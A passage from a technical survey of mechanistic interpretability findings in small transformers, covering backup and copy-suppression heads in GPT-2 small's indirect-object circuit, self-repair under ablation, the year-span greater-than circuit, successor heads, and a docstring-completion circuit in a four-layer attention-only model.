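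Every head passed the minimality test, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but the effects varied a great deal. Removing head 0.1 after the other duplicate token heads lowered the circuit's score from 1.90 to 0.60. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 only just passed. Removing either one lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41, even after the researchers had removed the name movers and the negative heads.

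The test is also lenient in that it counts a change in either direction. Head 9.6 is one of the three main name movers, yet removing it after the other two raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11. This shows that the head has an effect, but in the opposite direction from what you would expect from its name.

Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit for comparison, using the heads with the most obvious roles: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two each of the induction, duplicate token and previous token heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and its score was only 0.1 away from the model's. On faithfulness alone, the naive circuit would be the better explanation. It leaves out both the negative heads, which lower the score, and backup heads that raise it, so these omissions probably partly cancel.

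The completeness tests only partly separated the two circuits. Removing heads at random or by class easily showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the full model kept far more of its ability than the circuit did. The 13 extra heads in the other circuit made it robust to these removals, but both circuits had similarly large gaps when a greedy search looked for the worst removals.

### Heads that take over

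Most of the extra heads are backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues discovered by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they ablated all three known ones at once. They expected the model to fail, since these heads write most of the answer, but the logit difference fell by only about 5%.

They then repeated the path patching in the damaged model and found that heads that had contributed little earlier now had the largest direct effects on the output. They kept the eight strongest that did not belong to another class, with a 2% cutoff they called arbitrary. Only four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 prefers the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John".

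*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured again how the backup heads take over when the name movers are ablated. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backup heads at their normal output, so that they could not respond to the ablation, lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, so their extra output does keep it from falling further.

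The documented list of eight backup name movers is not the best one, though. Gong and colleagues ranked every head by how much its importance grows once the name movers are gone, and freezing the top eight on that ranking caused a drop of 0.90. They also ran a narrower version of the completeness test, which compares how much the circuit and the model each drop without the name movers. The two drops differed by 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and by 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding their own eight heads to the circuit without backups reduced the difference to 0.24.

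"Interpretability in the Wild" has to remove the name movers before looking for their backups, because ablating a dormant backup in an intact model changes nothing. A search that ablates one component at a time will therefore tend to miss the backups.

### Self-repair beyond the IOI task

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether backups also appear without dropout. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

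For each layer they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls under resample ablation of the layer. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, because later layers made up part of the loss. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that read from it.

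Later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less after an attention layer supporting that answer was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the response grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for nearly all of it.

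Ablating a whole layer is a large intervention, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead, and did it on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

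If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the model recovered almost nothing, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

Part of the repair comes from normalization. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything the other components wrote has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda gave a rough estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. It explains little of the IOI backup heads' behavior. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization fixed, the increase in those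 heads' importance was still about 80% as large.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part to individual MLP neurons. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often accounted for much of the effect, but which neurons mattered varied by prompt. In one model, no neuron ranked among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

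McGrath and colleagues regard the dropout explanation for self-repair as disproved. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in the Pythia models, which were likewise trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. Dropout could still strengthen self-repair in GPT-2 small, but testing that would require training the same model with and without dropout.

No replacement explanation is as simple. McGrath and colleagues suggested that training itself might occasionally break a component and so reward redundancy, but they called this conjecture. Rushing and Nanda proposed that each layer's role is to improve a provisional answer in the residual stream. On this view, several heads can move names, but once an early one has done so, the later ones have nothing left to correct. They supported this by observing that the IOI "backups" moved names in other text with nothing ablated. The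 backups also began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But the model did not seem to compensate in this way for the loss of previous token heads or induction heads, so the idea can't cover every kind of head.

### Heads that lower the right answer's score

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, were as puzzling as the backups because they attend to "Mary" as the name movers do but lower its score. On the copying test, repeated with the sign of the output reversed, these heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads help the model hedge its predictions, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

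In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict a second "love". Head 10.7 then attends back to the first "love" and lowers the token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". They called this copy suppression. In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so head 10.7 lowers its logit in the same way, even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

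The researchers first tested the account on the head's weights. According to the account, the head should suppress any token it attends to. For 84.70% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most. The head should also attend to the token the model is currently predicting. To test this, the researchers compared a query representing the prediction of one token with keys for every token in the vocabulary. The predicted token was the best match in 95.72% of cases.

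They then sampled predictions from OpenWebText, an open copy of the kind of web text GPT-2 was trained on. They drew the sample from the 5% of predictions where ablating the head hurt the model most. Those predictions account for half of the head's benefit. In about 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a token that had appeared in the context, and the head attended to that token and lowered its score.

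To cover the rest of the text as well, they removed everything from the head except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those only the part that lowered the token's own score. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

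$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

The result was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. These figures cover only the head's direct effect on the output, which is most of what it does, and the account can't be used to predict exactly how strongly the head will act in a given sentence. It is still a different kind of evidence from the IOI tests, because it covers one head on nearly any text GPT-2 small might read, while the IOI circuit covers 26 heads on 15 templates.

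McDougall and colleagues' results also suggest that Wang and colleagues were at least partly right about hedging. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 alone changed how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, enough to make the difference between slight overconfidence and slight underconfidence. McDougall and colleagues did not conclude that the head exists for this reason. It may have formed to correct earlier heads that copy too readily.

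### Whether ablation switches anything on

Copy suppression explains part of the self-repair in the IOI task. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the repair by later heads to this. The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to that name when the name movers are gone, and copy it.

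In both cases, a later head may just be doing what it always does, with a different input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is true of self-repair in general. They took pairs of IOI sentences with the names exchanged, and adjusted the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps between its values on the two sentences. At a "dose" $\lambda$ of 1 the output is normal, at 0 it favours neither name, and at −1 it favours the wrong one. A head that switches on in an emergency should contribute the same amount until some threshold and then jump. A head that always pushes against the name movers should follow a straight line:

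$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

$E$ is the head's contribution to the right answer, "own" is the part that does not depend on the name movers, and a negative slope $\gamma$ means that the head contributes more as the name movers weaken. Seven of the ten IOI heads in layers 10 and 11 fitted such a line, all with negative slopes. One of the seven was head 10.0, which Wang and colleagues had classed as a name mover. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.886, about seven times as steep as the next.

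The case is strong for 10.7 and weaker for the backups. Heads 10.1 and 10.6, two of those that most resemble name movers, showed no measurable response, although all ten heads fitted under a different choice of reference. The fits also use averages over 300 pairs of sentences, which could hide sudden switches that happen at different points in different sentences. Still, the backups were already contributing 0.57 in Gong and colleagues' intact model, so as a group they were never fully off. Opposition between components is also common in normal runs of other models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

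Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of repair on IOI sentences in larger models. In GPT-2 XL they ablated the ten heads that did most to retrieve the right name, and the rest of the network compensated for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalization for the rest.

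They then compared six Pythia models of different sizes, removing enough heads from each to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, compensated for the whole reduction, while the largest, with 12 billion, compensated for only about a quarter. One reason is that the small model had more suppression to release, since its suppression heads normally cancel about 25% of the logit difference, compared with 5% in the large one. If the trend holds elsewhere, ablation may be a more reliable guide to this kind of circuit in large models than in GPT-2 small. The 70% repair in Chinchilla 7B is a reason for caution, though it comes from a different task and from ablating whole layers.

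### Sentences built to fool the model

Finally, Wang and colleagues tested whether their explanation could predict a failure. The circuit finds the right name by detecting which name repeats, so repeating both names should cause errors. They therefore added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to their templates, after John and Mary are introduced and before John gives something away.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
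|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI sentences | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence repeats "John" | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence repeats "Mary" | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The second row is a control. An extra sentence does no harm by itself, so the damage must come from repeating the right name. This is what we would expect from the circuit, and the effect is large.

Wang and colleagues played down the result, noting that someone could have found such simple sentences without knowing the circuit, with enough effort. They also did not fully understand why the sentences work. In these sentences, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the prompts they had analyzed.

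The model's successes on these sentences are also hard to explain. Both names are repeated, so the three-step algorithm would remove both and leave no name to output, yet GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" more than three quarters of the time. Later researchers used prompts that repeat both names to examine the circuit itself.

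## How GPT-2 small completes a year span with a later year

Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible completion of "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". None of these numbers appears in the prompt, so attention heads can't copy the answer as they can in an IOI sentence. Hanna and colleagues found that attention heads in GPT-2 small bring the start year forward to the end of the prompt, and four late MLPs raise the scores of later years.

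### The prompts and the two metrics

Every prompt has the form "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is a century from 11 to 17 and YY is the last two digits of the start year. The nouns come from a list of 120 things that can have a duration, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage".

GPT-2's tokenizer limited which years the prompts could use. It splits most years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", but keeps common years whole, including multiples of 100 and years in the twentieth century. Because 1700 is a single token, "17" followed by "00" never occurs in normally tokenized text, so the researchers could not expect the model to predict "00". They excluded all single-token years. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining start years in each century, so that every prompt has at least one valid and one invalid answer.

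Their main metric, the *probability difference*, compares valid end years with invalid ones:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > \mathrm{YY}} p_y - \sum_{y \le \mathrm{YY}} p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the two-digit year $y$. A model that always answered "99" would score well on this without reading the start year. The second metric, *cutoff sharpness*, checks for that by comparing the years on either side of the start year:

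$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{\mathrm{YY}+1} - p_{\mathrm{YY}-1}$$

Both metrics range from −1 to 1. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%, and its top prediction was always a valid year. The probabilities drop again 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because the model has learned how long wars and dynasties usually last.

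The corrupted prompts, called the 01-dataset, replace YY with "01". "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17" still calls for a two-digit year, but almost any year is now valid. A component that normally raises the years after 32 will instead raise the years after 01, including many that are wrong for the original sentence. If the component matters, patching in its output on the 01 prompt therefore causes visible errors. Since both prompts call for a year, the method cannot show why GPT-2 small writes a year at all.

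### From the start year to the logits

Of the MLPs, 8, 9, 10 and 11 have the largest direct effects on the logits, and head 9.1 also has a clear direct effect. Tracing the inputs to these MLPs backwards showed that MLP 11 depends mostly on the three MLPs before it, MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 gets its information from heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

These heads attend from the end of the sentence to the last two digits of the start year. To see what the heads write at that final position, Hanna and colleagues multiplied their output by the unembedding matrix, a technique called the logit lens. When the start year is 1732, the heads promote "32" more than any other token in the vocabulary. Plotting start years against predicted years therefore gives a diagonal line. The heads mark the start year but do not separate later years from earlier ones.

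Heads 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads. The final "17" in the prompt repeats an earlier "17" that was followed by "32", so an induction head should attend to "32" and promote it. The heads' usual behaviour is useful here, whereas in the IOI circuit it only served to locate a name.

Unlike the heads, MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, which fills the upper-right triangle of the grid. MLP 11 does much the same but favours roughly the first 50 years after the start. MLP 8 shows a diagonal like the heads do, and affects the logits mainly through the later MLPs. The researchers measured this by patching each MLP's direct path to the logits separately from its paths through later MLPs.

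| MLP | Drop in performance, direct path patched | Drop in performance, paths through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Unlike in the IOI task, the MLPs directly perform much of the computation. They do most of the comparison, and the attention heads mainly supply the number to compare.

### Running the circuit alone

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave it the original prompts and gave the rest of the model the 01 prompts. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original. The cutoff sharpness was 8%, slightly higher than the full model's. When they swapped the inputs, giving the 01 prompts to the circuit and the original prompts to the rest of the model, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. The negative score is not surprising, because a circuit given "01" should favour years soon after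 1701, and for most prompts those come before the real start year.

This version of the circuit begins at the heads. The researchers also traced how the start year reaches them, from its own token through MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. With these parts added, the circuit scored 71.5%. The heads' queries still received clean input in this test, so the circuit does not explain how the heads come to attend to the start year. *Beyond Components* (2025), which splits attention heads into smaller parts, suggests that the mechanism for finding the year is spread out, because several separate directions in heads 6.9 and 9.1 attend strongly to the year's last two digits.

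*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) later applied stricter tests. It tested whether the circuit does as well as the full model, whether removing it leaves the rest of the model with no information about the task, and whether every edge is needed. The greater-than circuit failed all three tests, as did the IOI circuit. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges could be removed without making it less faithful, compared with about 20% for IOI, so it doesn't meet Hanna and colleagues' own definition of a circuit as a minimal subgraph. It was still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so Hanna and colleagues had found something real but had included too many edges.

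### How neurons combine to make a cutoff

Hanna and colleagues patched the direct path to the logits from each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10, which has the largest direct effect. Most of these patches made almost no difference.

No single neuron can do the comparison. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and its activation only scales that vector up or down. The MLP's contribution to the score of year $y$ is a sum over neurons:

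$$\text{contribution to } y = \sum_i a_i(\mathrm{YY})\,(w_i \cdot u_y)$$

The activation of neuron $i$ for the given start year is $a_i(\mathrm{YY})$, its output vector is $w_i$, and the unembedding vector for year $y$ is $u_y$. The start year affects only $a_i$, so it changes how strongly a neuron favours certain years but not which years it favours. The cutoff, however, has to move with the start year.

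Several neurons together can make the cutoff rise with the start year. Suppose one neuron fires when the start year is at least 25 and makes all end years up to 25 less likely, and two others do the same at 50 and 75. For a start year of 60, the first two fire and the cutoff is 50. For a start year of 80, all three fire and the cutoff is 75. More neurons with different thresholds would bring the cutoff closer to the start year.

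The real neurons are less regular. The fourth most important neuron makes later years more likely whatever the start year is, while the third has no effect for start years between about 10 and 50. But the ten most important neurons together roughly compute greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 compute it more sharply.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) looked for cleaner units than neurons. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, they replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP using only a few active features at a time. The most important features fired for a certain range of start years and raised the years that follow, much like the neurons in the made-up example. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching them took many more neurons. But the transcoder never matched the full model, and one feature that raised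 all years equally made the transcoder noticeably worse. The features also received the start year through head 9.1, as expected from the original circuit.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used transcoders that span several layers and found a less orderly set of features. One feature was active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promoted end years from about 10 to 30. Others tracked whether a number was odd or even. Several of the most influential features hardly depended on the start year, and one could promote "62" after a start year of 90. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711, for which a general preference for large numbers gives mostly right answers. Selecting features using many start years, as Dunefsky and colleagues did, would probably favour those that respond to the start year.

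### Successor heads

Head 9.1 is the only attention head with a large direct effect on the answer, and it has a role outside this task. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) described heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". Their test works like the copy score for name movers, except that a head passes for a token if the next item scores higher than any other item in the sequence. A *successor head* passes for more than half of the tokens in a set that includes numbers, days, months and letters. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but none in GPT-2 Large.

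Attention head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B, which favours the next item in a sequence, also has a "greater-than bias". Given "fifth", for example, it favours "sixth", but it also tends to score later ordinals above earlier ones. The bias is visible in the head's weights, without any prompt about ranges or durations. On ordinary text, predicting the next item accounted for about a third of the head's measured benefit, and predicting some other later item for about a tenth.

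Gould and colleagues also found ten directions in the head's input that represent a number's last digit, so "2", "32" and "February" share a direction. Subtracting the direction for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head output "eighth". These directions do not have the greater-than bias, so the head must get it from other information about the number.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, identified head 9.1 as a successor head in GPT-2 small, with a successor score of about 87 out of 100 on the numerals from 1 to 97. They studied prompts that give the start of a sequence for the model to continue, such as a list of people born in February, March and April. The model usually did not predict the next item until after MLP 9, so they concluded that this MLP is mainly responsible for the prediction and that head 9.1 may only strengthen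 it.

This complicates the division between heads that carry the start year and MLPs that compare it. Hanna and colleagues' examples of heads that promote the start year itself come from layers 7 and 8. A successor head should promote the next year, and if head 9.1 shares the Pythia head's bias, it also promotes years after that. Some of the comparison would then happen in attention.

A smaller model seems to have kept this head. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. DistilGPT-2 kept 87.7% of GPT-2's probability on valid end years, and its head 4.1 attended to the prompts in nearly the same way as head 9.1. On IOI sentences, DistilGPT-2 ranked the right name above the wrong one only 35.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for GPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the greater-than mechanism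 as having moved to an earlier layer. But DistilGPT-2 was initialized with weights from every other layer of GPT-2, and both heads are number 1 in their layer, so head 4.1 may well have developed directly from 9.1. The IOI circuit needs several stages of heads in sequence, which would be harder to preserve with half the layers missing.

### Other prompts that use the circuit

Hanna and colleagues tried other prompts in which a two-digit number comes next. Where the model predicted larger numbers, they ran the year-span circuit alone to see how much of that behaviour it reproduced.

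| Prompt | GPT-2 small predicts | Behaviour kept by the year-span circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Larger numbers, correctly | 98.8% |
| The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17 | Larger numbers, correctly | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Larger numbers, correctly | 67.8% |
| The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Larger numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
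| The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Larger numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | YY again | Model uses other components |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | Numbers on both sides of YY | Model uses other components |

For the rising list of numbers, the model used the whole year-span circuit plus MLP 7 and two more heads. Adding these raised the figure to 90.3%.

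The model makes two kinds of mistake. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", which calls for a larger number, it repeats YY instead of using the circuit, which would have given a correct answer. When a war "ended in" one year and "started in" another, or the dates are BC, the answer should be a smaller number, but the model uses the circuit anyway and predicts a larger one.

The researchers also gave the model lists of random four-digit numbers, where a larger next number is no more correct than a smaller one. After a short list, the model mostly predicted numbers larger than the last one. This preference, which came from the same circuit, faded as the list grew and was gone by about 20 numbers.

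### Between memorization and generalization

Hanna and colleagues asked whether GPT-2 small has learned a general rule for comparing numbers or has memorized which years come after which. They concluded that the answer is somewhere between the two. The circuit could work as a lookup table, with the heads delivering the start year and the MLPs retrieving the years stored as later. But the model also has to detect when a larger number is needed and find the number to compare against, and it does this for wars, prices and plain lists.

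The evidence against a general rule is fairly strong. The model cannot handle "smaller than", and it does not seem to depend much on an orderly representation of numbers. The researchers found such a representation when they reduced the input to the MLPs to two dimensions, where the start years lay in order along a curve, but removing those dimensions made little difference. Erasing everything about the start year that a linear probe could read from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

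The evidence that the model recognizes when it needs a larger number is weaker. It also uses the circuit for reversed sentences, BC dates and random lists, which would make more sense if giving a larger number were its default when one number follows another in the same format. Descending lists and "smaller than" do not trigger this default, but a loose sensitivity to format would still explain most of the results in the table.

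The answers alone also make it hard to tell a table from a rule, because there are fewer than 100 possible start years and a complete table would give the same answers as a rule. The features Dunefsky and colleagues found are better evidence. Each covers a range of years, which looks like neither a separate entry for every year nor a single comparison that works for any number. The parts involved are also not specific to sentences about wars. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) ranks small units of GPT-2 small's MLPs by their importance to this task, and two of the top three in layer 10 respond to numbers and years in ordinary Wikipedia text, such as "published in 1758".

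A more direct test would use pairs of numbers that never appeared together in GPT-2's training data, but OpenAI has not released the full dataset.

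## How a four-layer model completes Python docstrings

Unlike the greater-than circuit, where MLPs do most of the comparing, the docstring circuit uses only attention heads, because its model has no MLPs. The model, attn-only-4l, has four layers of eight heads each and is one of several toy language models that Neel Nanda trained on ordinary text and Python code. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studies how it predicts the names of a function's arguments in a docstring, the text that describes what a Python function does. Some later write-ups mistakenly place this circuit in GPT-2 small.

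### Choosing the task

Heimersheim and Janiak searched a set of Python code for places where the four-layer model did much better than a similar three-layer one. The clearest case was docstrings in this style:

```
def port(self, load, size, files, last):
    """river paper stone
    :param load: winter table
    :param size: garden light
    :param
```

The next word should be "files", because the docstring describes the arguments in the order the definition lists them. The researchers chose the names and descriptions at random, so the model couldn't use their meaning to find the answer. The model predicted the right name about 75% of the time.

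In the discussion under the post, the researchers called the three-layer model's failure a coincidence. The longest chain in their circuit has three heads, which would fit in three layers, and they later found that three-layer models with MLPs do the task without trouble. Nanda added that he had trained the models on only 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python, so the smaller model may have lacked data or capacity.

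A model could find the right name in at least three ways:

- **Matching:** find "size", the last argument described, in the definition and output the argument after it.
- **Counting:** on the third ":param" line, output the third argument.
- **Exclusion:** rule out the names that already appear twice, much as GPT-2 small does with "John", and prefer the earliest of the rest.

Heimersheim and Janiak were quite certain that the model uses both matching and counting to some degree. To study matching alone, they added more names to the definition, as in this example:

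```
def port(self, match, node, load, size, files, last):
```

Counting now gives "load" and exclusion gives "match", so only matching still leads to "files". The model did worse here, choosing the right name 56% of the time, compared with 17% for a random choice among the six arguments. Its average logit difference was only 0.5. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) later measured 65% on 10,000 prompts with the same layout, where the model chose from a fixed list of 14 names.

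### From the docstring to the answer

The circuit processes the docstring and the definition separately, then combines the results in the last layer:

1. In the docstring, head 0.2 marks "size" as a token that follows "param".
2. At the final "param", head 1.4 acts as an induction head. It attends to "size", which followed the previous "param", and copies that name to the final position.
3. In the definition, head 1.4 attends from the comma after "size" back to "size" and copies the name to the comma.
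4. Head 2.0 attends from "files" to that comma and copies "size" to the position of "files".
5. At the final "param", heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to the position in the definition that now carries the information "comes after size". They copy the name they find there, "files", into the output.

Step 1 provides the keys for the induction step, and step 3 provides the value that head 2.0 passes on. In the last step, the queries come from the docstring side and the keys from the definition side. Heimersheim and Janiak called heads 3.0 and 3.6 *argument mover heads* because they copy the argument's name, and noted that they resemble the name movers in the IOI circuit. The researchers inferred the connections from how the heads behaved, without checking the weights.

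The researchers' main evidence came from activation patching on batches of 50 prompts. They made three corrupted versions of each prompt. One replaced the answer in the function definition, another replaced the argument names before it, and the third replaced the names in the docstring. They patched activations from the corrupted runs into the clean run and scored the result as the logit of the right name minus the highest logit among the wrong names.

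When "size" and "load" differed in the definition, the position that mattered most moved later in the prompt with each layer. Patching had its largest effect at "size" before layer 1, at the comma after layer 1, at "files" after layer 2 and at the final "param" after layer 3. Patching single heads then showed which heads moved the information. When the names differed in the docstring, only "size" mattered.

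Head 0.2 does not show up in these experiments because every corrupted prompt still contains "param". The researchers found it by replacing the second "param" and looking for a layer 0 head with a suitable attention pattern, and they were less sure of its role.

In the docstring, "load" also follows a "param", so a simple induction head would attend to it as much as to "size", but head 1.4 attends much more to "size". Swapping the two names' positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position, made little difference, so these embeddings probably don't account for most of the preference, even though they are the obvious explanation.

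The information comes from head 0.4 instead. Its attention scores are roughly constant, and a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Later tokens therefore spread their attention over more tokens and give less to the start of the text, so the head's output indicates how far along the prompt a token is. When the researchers swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names, head 1.4 switched its preference to "load".

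### Running the circuit alone

The full circuit has eight heads. Besides those above, it includes head 0.5, which mostly re-encodes the current token, and head 1.2, which slightly reduces the argument movers' attention to names in the docstring. Heimersheim and Janiak tested the circuit by resample-ablating the model's other 24 heads.

| Heads left running | Right name chosen |
|---|---|
| All 32 | 56% |
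| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |
| The eight-head circuit | 42% |
| The circuit plus 1.0 | 48% |
| The circuit plus 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |

The eight-head circuit covers about two thirds of the distance from chance to the full model's accuracy. But the full model includes heads 0.0 and 2.2, which make it worse at this task and which the circuit leaves out. Without those two heads, the model reaches 72%, and the circuit covers less than half the distance from chance to that figure. Even with three more heads, the circuit remains well short of 72%.

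The test also left all connections among the eight heads in place, so it checks the list of heads but not the connections described in the five steps. Other ways of scoring the same eight heads give different figures. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), for example, reports 54% for prompts the full model gets right. Conmy and colleagues also used the circuit to test ACDC, their automated search method.

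### Matching names or counting positions

*Case Study*, an online assessment of the docstring circuit, argues that the circuit may not perform "variable binding", meaning keeping track of which name belongs to which argument. The circuit might only copy by position, giving the third docstring line the third argument. According to *Case Study*, both explanations predict the same answers on every prompt tested.

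In the longer prompt, however, the added arguments mean that the third docstring line needs the *fifth* argument, so plain counting gives the wrong name. Always taking the fifth argument would also work, since all the longer prompts share one layout, but the model never trained on these prompts and had no reason to learn that rule. The patching results are stronger evidence against counting. Replacing "size" in the definition with a random word ruins the model's performance, even though every argument stays in the same place. The replacement would not affect a circuit that only counted positions.

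Counting may still help on ordinary docstrings. Accuracy fell from 75% to 56% when the extra names made counting useless, as you would expect if the model had been using it. But Heimersheim and Janiak point out that the longer prompt is also more unusual and has a less obvious answer, so the drop does not show how much counting contributes.

The assessment's doubt about the term "variable binding" is better supported. Heimersheim and Janiak called the algorithm "docstring induction" instead. Their circuit matches a name and copies what comes just after it, which doesn't require representing what an argument is. Definitions with default values, such as `size=None, files`, would be a better test because the next argument is further from the name, but the researchers did not run the circuit on them.

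### A head with several functions

Head 1.4 has two roles in the circuit and attends to different places in each. At the final "param" it is an induction head. At the comma it is what Heimersheim and Janiak call a *fuzzy previous token head*, which attends to the last few tokens and sometimes to the current one. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, the induction heads attend as their name suggests, and later heads use the result in an unusual way.

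To see what makes head 1.4 change its behavior, the researchers gave the model short sequences of a chosen token, three random words and the chosen token again. From the last token, an induction head should attend to the first random word and a previous token head to the third. With "param" as the chosen token, head 1.4 behaved like an induction head. With a comma, it attended mostly to the comma and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the marker at the start of the text, which the researchers took to mean that the head was inactive.

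The current token does not fully determine how head 1.4 behaves. When the third word was an equals sign, the head acted as an induction head even at a comma. Heimersheim and Janiak suspected this helps with default values in function definitions.

Janiak and others returned to the head in November 2023. They ran the model on 5,000 samples of its training data and collected about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern. Each row shows how the head divides its attention from one token. They labelled a row only if simple behaviours accounted for at least 95% of it. Attending to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity. Many rows fit none of their categories, including about 87% of those for two common tokens that start an indented line. In many of these, the head seemed to attend to an earlier line with a bigger indent.

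They then built prompts for three of the behaviours. For each behaviour, they ablated the head at the single token where that behaviour should matter, by making the head attend only to the start of the text.

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Prompts | Right token ranked first, before and after | Average probability of the right token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
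| Attending to a bigger indent | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous token | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

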